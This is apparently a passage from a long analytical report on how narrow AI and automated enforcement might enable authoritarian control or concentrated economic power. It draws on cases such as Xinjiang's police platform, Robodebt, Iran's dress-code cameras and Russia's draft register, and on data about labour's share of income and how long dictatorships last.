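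Police in Xinjiang used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the data system that flagged more than 24,000 people in one week of 2017. Human Rights Watch reverse engineered a police app connected to it and reported in 2019 that the reasons for suspicion included using too much electricity and avoiding the front door. Checkpoints linked to the platform could stop people from leaving their home area. This restriction was almost fully automated, but officials decided who went to the camps, and their discretion still mattered. Wang Yongzhi, the Communist Party official in charge of Yarkand county, quietly released more than 7,000 detainees, according to internal documents that The New York Times published in 2019. The party removed and prosecuted him. An automated system would have given him fewer opportunities to release people.

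Iran began using cameras to enforce its compulsory hijab rules in April 2023. Two months later a police spokesman said the police had sent almost a million text warnings about women seen unveiled in cars, issued about 133,000 orders to keep a vehicle off the road for a set period, and confiscated 2,000 cars. The messages went to the registered owner, who was not always the woman in the photograph. This was quieter for the authorities than sending patrols to drag women into vans, a practice that had led to the death of Mahsa Amini and nationwide protests in 2022. But large numbers of women kept going out unveiled, and in December 2024 the government shelved a much harsher hijab law that parliament had passed. The existing dress code remained in force, though many women in Tehran openly ignored it.

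Russia's electronic draft register comes closest to perfect enforcement. In the past, a man could avoid conscription by not being at home when someone came to deliver the summons. Under an April 2023 law, a summons counts as delivered seven days after it appears in an online register, whether or not he has read it. He may not leave the country once it appears. If he fails to report within 20 days, he can lose the right to drive, take out a loan or register property. Men can also receive the summons through the government services website, which many Russians had joined to book doctors' appointments or pay fines. After repeated delays, the state had begun sending electronic summonses in Moscow and a few other regions by late 2025. How many men it has penalised is unclear.

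American immigration enforcement in 2025 and 2026 was deliberately harsh, and it matched people to records carelessly. In spring 2025, officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a criminal records database and got about 6,400 matches. They then cancelled thousands of students' immigration records, in some cases over minor charges that prosecutors had dropped. Judges ordered many of the records restored, and the government reversed the policy in late April. That same month, the administration added more than 6,000 living immigrants to the Social Security Administration's list of dead people, which can cut someone off from work, banking and benefits. The administration didn't need to build a new system, because the list already existed to prevent fraud.

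Immigration officers also began scanning faces in the street with a phone app. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said officials had told his staff that agents could treat a match as definitive, even if a birth certificate contradicted it. An officer who follows that rule leaves the decision to arrest to the software. Ball imagines the government going further by infiltrating protest groups with AI personas and loading the members' faces into recognition systems before a march, and argues that all the technology for this already exists.

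### Why some systems ended and others did not

| Case | Began | What happened later | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | 2013 | Fully automated findings ended in 2015 | Lawsuits and press reports |
| Robodebt | 2015 | Ended in November 2019 | Two court cases |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Risk model from 2013 | Harsh rule fell in 2019, cabinet resigned in 2021 | Journalists, two members of parliament and an inquiry |
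| US student records | Spring 2025 | Reversed within weeks | Many lawsuits at once |
| Iran's dress-code cameras | April 2023 | Enforcement weakened, law remained | Mass disobedience |
| Xinjiang's police platform | About 2016 | Many camps closed from 2019, long prison sentences continued | No domestic court or election |
| Russia's draft register | Law of April 2023 | Expanding in 2025 | No effective opposition |

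These systems were stopped when victims could take their case to someone with the power to intervene. Lack of exposure was rarely the obstacle, since the public knew about Robodebt's errors by January 2017 and researchers abroad described the Xinjiang platform while it was in use. The link between redress and stopping a system is partly circular, because countries with independent courts are also less likely to build systems for persecuting people. But Privacy International found that the technologies it studied often leave people without redress, in democracies as well as dictatorships.

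Courts also need a law that the system breaks. Judges could stop Robodebt because Australian law required officials to use people's actual fortnightly income. Russia's register follows the law that created it, so an honest judge would have little to correct. The Dutch case falls between these two, since the country's highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rule for years before reversing its position.

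Elections did more to establish what had happened than to stop it. The party that won Australia's 2022 election had promised the Robodebt inquiry, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Bill Shorten (2021), then an opposition politician, complained that no Australian minister had lost their job over the scheme, whereas the whole Dutch government had resigned. But the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, won an election two months after resigning and returned to office.

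One scandal may make the next easier to stop. *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations* (Tse, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Australia's treasurer paused a batch of Tax Office letters about unpaid pension contributions after critics compared them to Robodebt. The Tax Office defended its work, and the comparison may have been unfair.

Only Xinjiang clearly reached the scale of a catastrophe. Researchers commonly estimate that the Chinese government detained about a million people there, and millions more lived under close monitoring. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. Even in Xinjiang, automated enforcement did not cause the catastrophe alone. Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people, but Australia's institutions survived it. Iran's dress code restricts tens of millions of women, but it did so for decades before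 the state began using cameras to enforce it. Russia's register could affect millions of men if the state uses it for another mass mobilisation.

### Fairer machines and better records

Defenders of automation can point out that human discretion is often worse than it sounds. An officer who lets one driver off may stop another because of race. Hartzog and colleagues, who want to preserve some inefficiency, cite the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh's point that American police often use minor traffic offences as an excuse to look for other crimes. Joh notes that automated traffic enforcement could eliminate many of those stops. Cameras also can't be bribed, and Browne and colleagues list biometric cards and satellites among the tools that have helped to reduce corruption and deforestation.

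Automation makes treatment more consistent, but not necessarily fair. The Dutch risk model counted foreign nationality as a risk factor in every application. A biased model can be easier to investigate than a biased official, because investigators can run it again with a different nationality and see what changes. But they need access to the model, and governments that use such systems for repression have little reason to grant it.

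Records can also help a government correct its mistakes. Once Australia's government accepted that the debts were unlawful, it used its own files to identify and refund about 381,000 people. No one could find and compensate every driver the police had ever stopped unfairly. In a dictatorship, however, such files would show which officials had been lenient, and an official like Wang Yongzhi might be stopped before he had released the first hundred detainees.

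Hartzog and colleagues propose that whenever a government automates one stage of enforcement, it should keep human involvement and delay in another. If cameras detect offences, for instance, an officer should review the cases. Iowa City went further and banned automated traffic tickets unless an officer or parking attendant had witnessed the offence and issued the ticket in person. Such rules deliberately give up some of the savings from automation, so a government under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to drop them.

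Appeal rights are the most common safeguard. Robodebt had them, but they failed because each victim had to understand and challenge the debt alone, and the department could keep using its method however many cases it lost. An appeal protects other people only if a ruling against the method stops the whole system and no penalty applies until someone has heard the case.

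## Concentrated economic power

Concentrated economic power is control by a few owners over income, markets or infrastructure that others cannot do without. A company lacks a government's legal authority, so it usually gets power by owning something people need. The fear is that narrow AI could give a few owners so much power that voters and governments could no longer restrain them.

### Four kinds of concentration

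People who worry about AI and economic power may mean any of four things, which do not always occur together and are not equally dangerous.

One risk is that income shifts from labour to capital, so that wages and benefits make up less of what an economy earns, and profits, rent and interest make up more. This doesn't have to make anyone poor. Norway's government, for example, collects much of the country's oil income and invests it for the whole population. The shift could become a catastrophe if total wages fell far and millions of people had no other income.

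Wealth inequality depends on who owns the capital. Pension funds hold shares for ordinary workers, but the richest 10% of American households own close to 90% of the shares that households hold, so higher profits go mostly to people who are already rich. Extreme inequality could damage a society's basic institutions if rich people used their money to control elections, courts or the news.

Market concentration means a few companies make most of the sales in a market. Its usual harms are high prices and poor service, which fall far short of a catastrophe. Very simple software can have a similar effect even in a market with many sellers. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose programs recommend rents to landlords, alleging that it helped competing landlords share private data and keep rents high. RealPage denied wrongdoing and agreed to a settlement in 2025.

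Control of infrastructure is the most direct danger. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. A company that ran a country's payment system or hospital software could harm millions of people by switching it off, or get concessions from the government by threatening to.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs set a higher threshold than any of these. They reserve the term for cases in which AI helps a small group severely disempower most people, in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

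### The argument

The argument that narrow AI could lead to a catastrophe through economic power has five premises:

1. Narrow automation moves income from workers to owners.
2. A few companies own the systems that do the automating.
3. Wealth buys political power.
4. Citizens lose bargaining power when the state no longer needs them as workers or taxpayers.
5. The result resists correction.

There is good evidence for the first premise and some for the next two. The fourth is the hardest to defend without assuming general intelligence, and the fifth partly depends on it.

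### How automation moves income

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales. Automation transfers some of these tasks to machines. In the simplest version of the model, every task earns a fixed share of the economy's income, which gives two equations:

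labour's share of income = share of tasks that people still do

total wages = output × labour's share

Suppose that output is 100 and machines do 40% of the tasks, so workers receive 60. If machines take over another 10% of the tasks, labour's share falls to 50%. Output then has to rise to 120 for total wages to stay at 60.

| | Tasks people do | Output | Total wages | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
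| Before | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| More automation, same output | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| More automation, output up 20% | 50% | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| The same, plus new tasks for people | 60% | 120 | 72 | 48 |

An economy growing at 2% a year takes about nine years to grow by 20%. If the extra automation took that long, total wages would not grow in that time, while owners' income would rise by half.

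Automation that is only modestly productive is worse for wages than highly productive automation, because it displaces just as many workers while adding little to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. Many narrow AI systems could fall into this category.

Automation has not impoverished workers in the past because new technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines, as the last row of the table shows. Labour's share of income in American farming fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870 as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread. But industry was growing and creating new kinds of jobs, and labour's share of income there rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890.

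Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 automation reduced demand for American labour by 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017 automation reduced it by 0.70% a year, while new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. The net change in tasks cut labour demand by about 10% over those thirty years. They infer these figures from changes in labour's share of income that wages and the cost of capital don't explain, and they assume competitive markets. They could therefore be attributing to automation some effects of weaker unions or more powerful employers.

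These machines were mostly industrial robots, machine tools and office software, all narrow, so the first premise does not need general intelligence. It is better supported for individual companies than for whole economies. Restrepo's review *Automation* (2023) finds that labour's share usually falls in companies that automate. The effect on the whole economy is harder to determine, because automation can also raise wages and move business to other industries.

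Workers lose less of their share of income while automation is partial. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work, and labour's share of income eventually falls to zero. If machines can do only half of the tasks, a simple model leaves workers with half of the income. They might keep more, because when machines make some tasks very cheap, the tasks that still need people tend to account for more of the total cost.

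### How much of this is happening now

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits for American employees made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported that corporate profits reached a record share. The other 50.4% includes profits, the earnings of self-employed people, some taxes and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment.

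A second official measure of the labor share covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. It fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026).

Most of the decline in labour's share of income came before modern AI. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. It fell from 63.9% in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) to an average of 55.6% this decade (Fortune, 2026). That drop is about three-quarters of the total fall since 2000. Even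 if AI had caused all of the rest, which is unlikely, it would have moved less than 3% of income from workers to owners.

The other causes include weaker unions and the movement of well-paid jobs abroad, according to GDN Online, a Bahraini news site. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the gap between pay and profits mostly predate the AI boom, but he also said that 50% is not a floor.

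If AI is already replacing workers, beginners may be affected first, because employers can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to show that, since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. The comparison accounted for company-wide shocks, such as a fall in sales, but could not fully rule out other causes, including higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology.

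*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. It linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The two results are compatible, since a company can hire fewer beginners while its existing staff keep their jobs and pay. Both studies used data from before 2026, when AI agents became much more capable, so they probably understate the current effect.

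### Who owns the systems

Nvidia sold 83% of AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the computing capacity used for AI.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion for 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Few newcomers could match that. According to its securities filing of 2 November, Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It still made an operating loss. At that rate, its annual revenue would be less than 0.1% of world output. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* points out that no company earns as much as 1%.

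No single company owns the whole AI industry, even though some have high market shares. Nvidia depends on TSMC to make its chips, and the cloud companies compete with one another and design their own chips. Competition has also made AI much cheaper. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of matching a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

Falling prices limit what AI companies can earn, so the gains may go to their customers. Workers benefit as consumers, but many of the customers are businesses, and cheaper AI gives businesses more reason to automate. Competition among AI companies therefore weakens the second premise much more than the first.

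The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the leading ones. This is a reason to doubt that a few developers will gain concentrated economic power, especially when the AI is narrow. A company that wants to sort invoices or score insurance claims doesn't need the newest model, so a developer that raised its prices would soon lose such customers.

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, agree that open models help counter concentrated power, but only to a limited extent. A country that stops depending on a foreign developer's model may still need chips from the same few suppliers. Institutions also tend to choose large providers because they offer support and contractual guarantees. The paper compares control of chips, cloud services and models to control of the SWIFT payment network, which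 lets governments pressure other countries by threatening to cut them off. Open-weight models do little to reduce that threat if they run on computers that belong to someone else.

### Does wealth buy political power?

Ngo argued in a 2021 essay that inequality matters in the long term mainly because of its effect on political power. If AI makes the world much richer and poor people keep roughly the political power they have today, they can vote to redistribute the gains. He therefore treated concerns about inequality, to a first approximation, as part of the worry about totalitarianism.

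In the earlier example, owners' income rose from 40 to 60 while wages stayed at 60. If a government taxed half of that increase and gave the money to workers, workers would have 70 and owners would have 50, still 10 more than before. Redistribution on this scale is affordable, but governments might not do it.

Rich people already try to influence such decisions. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Heavy spending does not always succeed, however. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion on his 2020 presidential campaign and won only the caucus in American Samoa.

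Studies of wealth's influence on policy also disagree. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page compared 1,779 proposed American policies with opinion surveys and found that rich people and business groups had substantial influence, and average citizens almost none. But Branham, Soroka and Wlezien showed in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that rich and middle-class Americans agreed on nearly 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more than half the time. Wealth brings influence, but these studies do not show that it lets a few owners overrule everyone else.

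Voters can also influence only the taxes that their own government can collect. More than 1.5 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs, many of them for American clients. If narrow AI replaced most of these workers, the profits would go largely to foreign companies, and Filipino voters would have no say in how the United States taxed those profits. Ngo expected people in rich countries to support more aid if inequality between countries grew. Many rich countries, including the United States, have since cut their aid budgets.

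### The comparison with oil states

Some writers on AI call the fourth premise the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that is supposed to affect countries rich in oil. A government that relies on income tax has a selfish reason to educate its people and keep them healthy, because productive workers pay more tax. That reason is weaker if most of its revenue comes from oil. Similarly, a government that got most of its money from AI companies might stop investing in its citizens and listening to them.

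The evidence on oil partly supports this idea. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. No country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. There is also some evidence that taxes make people watch their government more closely. In a field experiment in Indonesia that Ross describes, people prompted to think of public money as their own taxes monitored officials more, while those who thought of it as a windfall did not.

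Haber and Menaldo (2009) objected that most studies compared countries that may differ in many ways besides oil. They followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on resources did not make them less democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found no clear oil curse before the 1970s but a strong one since about 1980. After 1980, countries without significant oil production became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments nationalising oil companies in the 1970s and keeping profits that had previously gone to a few foreign firms.

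Oil seems to have protected dictators once the state received the money, but AI profits currently go to private companies. The closest parallel would be a government that owned its country's AI companies or got most of its revenue from them. Rich democracies are far from this, since taxes on all corporate profits brought in only about 12% of tax revenue in the average OECD country in 2022.

The effect on existing democracies is also much less certain. Ross found some studies in which oil made democracies more stable, some in which it made no difference, and some in which it helped bring down democracies in poorer countries. Dictators also differ in how they spend oil money. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, but between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman and only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

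People can also keep political power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Similarly, Ngo thought that moral concern among elites, backed by public opinion, did more to end abuses such as the slave trade than the victims' bargaining power did. That may understate the importance of slave revolts, but Britain did give up a profitable trade.

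If automation stays partial, the fourth premise is weak, because a state whose workers still do half of the tasks needs their labour and taxes, and they can still strike. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that the harm does not require full automation, because each reduction in the state's dependence on its citizens weakens their position somewhat. That is plausible, but a somewhat weaker position is still far from having no influence. Partial automation affects the second and third premises less, because a few companies can own important infrastructure and lobby governments however many people have jobs.

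### How dominant companies have lost power

The worst historical case is the East India Company, a British trading company with its own army. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. It kept collecting them through the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people and perhaps ten million. By the early nineteenth century its army had around 200,000 soldiers, about twice as many as the British army.

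Many members of Parliament owned shares in the East India Company, and Parliament took control of it slowly. It began to regulate the company in 1773, ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858, after a major rebellion. By then, the company had ruled parts of India for 93 years. The British government ruled for another 89 years before Indians regained power.

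American companies with great economic power but no army were less destructive. Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil around 1880. In 1911 the Supreme Court broke it into 34 companies, but by then its share had fallen to about 65%, partly because rivals had opened new oil fields in Texas. The break-up made the company's founder, John D. Rockefeller, even richer, because his shares in the new companies rose in value.

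AT&T controlled most American telephone service for much of the twentieth century. The government sued it in 1949 and accepted a mild settlement in 1956, then sued again in 1974 and broke it up in 1984. New technology also helped, because competitors had begun to carry long-distance calls by microwave radio.

Courts have recently been more cautious. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but restricted its exclusive deals and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He cited competition from AI chatbots as one reason for restraint. Two months later another judge ruled that Meta did not have a monopoly in social networking, because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The government appealed both decisions in early 2026.

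Both lawsuits began in 2020, so each market had changed a great deal by the time the judge ruled. Such change is reassuring if new competitors reliably appear. However, Google is one of the leading developers of the chatbots that are supposed to threaten its search business, so a new technology does not necessarily put different companies in control of a market.

These cases are some evidence that a country with working courts and elections can reverse concentrated economic power, although doing so may take decades. They may make this look easier than it is, because governments broke up several of the best-known monopolies. Economic power seems to last longer when the owners also rule the country. Saudi Arabia's government completed its takeover of the country's main oil company in 1980, and the royal family that controls that government has never faced a national election or an independent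 court.

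## How severe and how lasting authoritarian rule has been

Authoritarian governments caused some of the worst catastrophes of the twentieth century, and several stayed in power for generations, all without AI. Their record is a baseline for the arguments about control and enforcement. Narrow AI systems would make such rule more dangerous only if they made it more destructive, longer-lasting or harder to recover from.

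### Three of the deadliest cases

| Case | Estimated deaths | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Famine during China's Great Leap Forward, 1959–61 | 15–45 million | 2–7% |
| Soviet Union under Stalin, late 1920s to 1953 | 6–20 million | 4–13% |
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, 1975–79 | 1.2–2.8 million | 13–30% |

The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China and force its farmers into communes, caused a famine. Scholars estimate the death toll by counting excess deaths, those above the number expected in normal times, but they disagree about what was normal. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand a year lowers the estimated toll over three years by about two million.

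Official Chinese figures imply about 15 million deaths in the Great Leap Forward famine, but local officials left many deaths unregistered. The Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng estimated 36 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter at least 45 million. The historian Cormac Ó Gráda objected that Dikötter's normal death rate of about 10 per thousand was implausibly low for such a poor country. A rate of 15 per thousand would lower Dikötter's estimate by almost ten million.

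Historians of Stalin's rule mainly disagree about which deaths to blame on the government. Soviet archives record about 800,000 executions for political crimes and roughly 1.6 million deaths in labour camps and colonies. The famine of 1930–33, which followed the forced collectivisation of farms, killed at least 5.5 million people. Timothy Snyder estimates that Stalin's government deliberately killed about six million people, and puts the total at nine million when foreseeable deaths are included. Robert Conquest's estimate of 20 million dates from 1968, when historians could not yet use the archives. The famine hit some regions harder than others, and killed about a quarter of the population in Kazakhstan.

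The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, emptied Cambodia's cities and forced people to work on the land. Its victims died from execution, hunger, disease and overwork. The range in the table comes from the demographer Patrick Heuveline, whose central estimate is 1.9 million deaths. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how many people lived in Cambodia in 1975. The Khmer Rouge killed a larger share of its country's population than Mao or Stalin did, using very little technology. It ruled for less than four years before a Vietnamese invasion removed it.

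These three cases are extremes. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, including India and Indonesia, home to 74% of the world's people in total. The report comes from V-Dem, a research project that uses expert ratings to score how democratic countries are. Most of the 92 have never killed people on a scale close to that of Mao or Stalin. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, considers the present decline of democracy slower and less violent than those of the twentieth century, according to the analysis site Re: Russia.

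### Harm without mass killing

A government can do great harm to people it does not kill. North Korea rates families by their supposed loyalty, and a low rating can keep someone out of university, a good job or the capital. People need permission to travel within the country, and the state may punish relatives for one person's offence. In 2014 a United Nations commission of inquiry estimated that between 80,000 and 120,000 people were in political prison camps and found that the government had committed crimes against humanity.

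North Korea also had a famine in the 1990s, which probably killed between 600,000 and one million people, or 3–5% of the population, though published estimates range much more widely. But a death toll doesn't cover most of what the government has done. Severity also depends on how many people are harmed and for how long. The government has ruled since 1948, and about 26 million people live under it today. In total, North Koreans have lived more than a billion person-years under its rule.

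Technology has made their situation worse. In September 2025 the UN human rights office reported that surveillance had become more pervasive over the previous decade, partly because of new technology, and that the state had executed people for distributing foreign films and television. Few outsiders can inspect the systems, so it is hard to say how much of the surveillance involves AI.

### Dictatorships last longer, but revolutions are more common

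The typical dictatorship lasted about ten years in the period from 1946 to 2000, and nearly 25 years in the period since. Democracy Digest takes these figures from an essay by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, who also carried out the study of digital repression. The figures are for regimes, which can outlast several leaders, as North Korea's has.

The increase in how long authoritarian regimes last is smaller when the periods are divided at the end of the Cold War. *The Long Haul* (Rourke, 2025) reports an average of about 12 years for 1946–89 and 20 years since the Cold War ended. The type of regime makes at least as much difference as the period. The paper also reports averages of nine years for military regimes, 15 for regimes built around one leader, and 35 for single-party regimes.

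Some of the increase may have causes other than rulers getting better at staying in power. Dozens of countries became independent in the decades after 1945, so their first regimes could not be old before the 1980s. Many weak dictatorships then fell around the end of the Cold War, which would raise the average age of the remaining regimes even if none had become stronger.

Yet revolutions have also become more common. Authoritarian countries had about one revolution for every 51 country-years (one country observed for one year) in 1971–99, and about one for every 22 after 2000. In a world with 100 authoritarian countries, that would be a rise from about two revolutions a year to between four and five. The political scientist Mark Beissinger, cited by Grinin and Grinin, also found an increase over a longer period, from 2.44 new revolutionary episodes a year in 1900–49 to 2.80 in 1950–84 and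 4.10 in 1985–2014.

Both trends can be real, because a revolution is only one way for a regime to end, and many revolutions fail. In the following example, only the revolution rates are real figures. Of 100 dictatorships in a typical year before 2000, two face a revolution, and one of them falls. Another seven fall because of coups or for other reasons, so the total risk of falling that year is 8%. After 2000, between four and five face a revolution. If a third of these revolutions succeed, about 1.5 regimes fall, and if only 2.5 fall for other reasons, the total risk is 4%. The average regime then lasts twice as long, even though revolutions have more than doubled, because its yearly risk of falling has halved.

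Coups became rarer, and Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest this was partly because Western governments began to suspend aid to countries where soldiers had overthrown an elected government. The trend in the success rate of revolutions is less clear. In a 2022 interview with Review of Democracy, *Revolutions have succeeded more often in our time*, Beissinger argues that the rate has risen over the long run, though the results have become more ambiguous. Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns did worse in the 2010s, but that finding covers a shorter period and a different set of movements, so it may not conflict with Beissinger's.

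Some of the new revolutions happened in countries that were not dictatorships. UNU-WIDER's *Democracies are no longer immune to revolution* describes uprisings in nearly 20 democracies this century, including Lebanon and Iraq. These uprisings help explain Beissinger's worldwide totals, but not the rise from one in 51 to one in 22, which covers only authoritarian countries.

The newest data show that revolutions are still occurring. In *New Opportunities for Analyzing Revolutions*, Ustyuzhanin, Semichev and Korotayev (2025) identify three waves since 2000: the "colour revolutions" of 2000–09, the Arab Spring and its aftermath in 2010–14, and a wave that began around 2018 and has no common name. Their database, from HSE University in Moscow, runs to 2024.

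More than half of the autocratic regimes that have broken down since the Second World War gave way to another autocracy. Iranians, for example, overthrew the shah in 1979 and have lived under clerical rule since. Figures on how long regimes last therefore understate how long people may go without a say in who governs them.

### From yearly risk to lifespan

If a regime has the same chance p of collapsing every year, two formulas describe how long it will last:

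average lifespan = 1 / p

chance of lasting n years = (1 − p)ⁿ

The study of digital repression found that regimes had an average 3.7% risk of ending each year, which corresponds to a lifespan of about 27 years. That is close to the lifespan of nearly 25 years for dictatorships since 2000.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Average lifespan | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
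|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 0.5% | 0.003% | almost zero |
| 4% | 25 years | 13% | 1.7% | almost zero |
| 2% | 50 years | 36% | 13% | almost zero |
| 1% | 100 years | 61% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 95% | 90% | 37% |

If a regime's yearly risk of falling drops from 4% to 2%, its average lifespan doubles, but it becomes almost eight times as likely to last a century. A modest improvement in a ruler's tools could therefore make dictatorships that last a lifetime or more much more common. But a regime with a 2% yearly risk has practically no chance of lasting a thousand years. Even at 0.1%, far below the average for any period in the data, it would more likely than not fall within that time.

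Regimes don't all face the same risk of falling, and this makes long survival more likely than the average risk suggests. Suppose half of all new regimes have a yearly risk of 7% and half have a risk of 1%. The average is still 4%, but about 18% would last a century, almost all from the safer half, compared with 1.7% if every regime had a 4% risk. China's Communist Party has ruled for 77 years and North Korea's regime for 78, both longer than the 74 years of communist rule in Russia.

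A regime's risk of collapse can also rise suddenly. The Assad family had ruled Syria for 54 years and survived more than a decade of civil war when a rebel offensive overthrew it in less than two weeks in late 2024. Long survival is some evidence that a regime is strong, but it doesn't prove that the yearly risk has reached zero. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, found that breakdowns of all kinds of regime have come in cycles, with no steady trend, so the low rate of the past 25 years may not last.

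### How often democracies recover

V-Dem's researchers have also studied how often countries recover after becoming less democratic. The 2024 draft of *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues) uses an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1, and counts a decline if the score falls by at least 0.10 in total. The researchers call it a turnaround, or in later work a U-turn, if an equally substantial improvement begins no more than five years after the decline ends.

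They found that 98 of the 204 declines in democracy that ended between 1900 and 2022 (48%) were turned around. Slides by Nord (2025), with revised data, give 102 of 198 (52%). The draft put the rate at 70% for declines since the mid-1990s and 42% for earlier ones. In 93% of the turnarounds, the country ended up about as democratic as it was before the decline, or more so.

Argentina shows how the five-year rule works. After a coup in 1966, its score fell from 0.52 to 0.1. It began to recover in 1972, exactly five years after the decline ended, and reached 0.57 by 1974, so the database counts this as a turnaround. Another coup followed in 1976, and an elected government replaced that dictatorship in 1983. The gap this time was six years, so the database doesn't count this recovery as a turnaround, although Argentina has been a democracy ever since. Many of the declines that did not reverse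 quickly were therefore far from permanent.

In other ways the figures are too optimistic, because they leave out 40 declines that were still going on in 2022. If none of those reversed, the draft's overall reversal rate would be 40%. Some recoveries also owed little to the country's own people. A group of these were in European countries that Germany and its allies had occupied in the Second World War, and foreign armies did much to bring them about.

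In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) drew a much gloomier conclusion from the same data. Of 68 cases in which a country returned to roughly its earlier score, 36 began and ended without democracy. Before 1994, more than 80% of countries that returned to democracy kept their regained level for five years, but only about one in ten has since. The two that did so, Mali and Malawi, both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

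Vox's *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025) compared the two studies and found them more consistent than they look. One measures whether countries recover, and the other measures whether the recovery lasts. The second test is also strict, because a country can fail it by slipping below its regained score while remaining a democracy.

Bianchi and colleagues think democratic recoveries fail partly because autocrats leave loyal judges, officials and repressive laws behind. In Poland, the ruling party lost power in 2023, but the constitutional court it had filled with allies kept obstructing the new government. New leaders may also like the powers they inherit. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema, who had been jailed by his predecessor, won the presidency in 2021 promising more democracy, but his government later restricted the opposition and passed an intrusive cybercrime law. An elected leader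 who inherited a surveillance network could similarly find it useful and might never take it down.

Since the original study's data ended, more countries have continued to become less democratic than more democratic. The 2026 V-Dem report found 44 countries becoming less democratic at the end of 2025, including the United States, and only 18 becoming more democratic. Ten of the 18 were recovering from an earlier decline. Brazil and Poland were still recovering, and Botswana, Guatemala and Mauritius had joined them, but Zambia was slipping back. According to the 2024 draft, about 28 of the 40 unfinished declines would reverse if the recent rate continued, but it is too early to say whether they will.

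### Damage that outlives a regime

Some effects of authoritarian rule outlast the government. The best evidence on the lasting effects of surveillance comes from East Germany. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) examines whether people from places with more Stasi informers were still worse off after German reunification in 1990.

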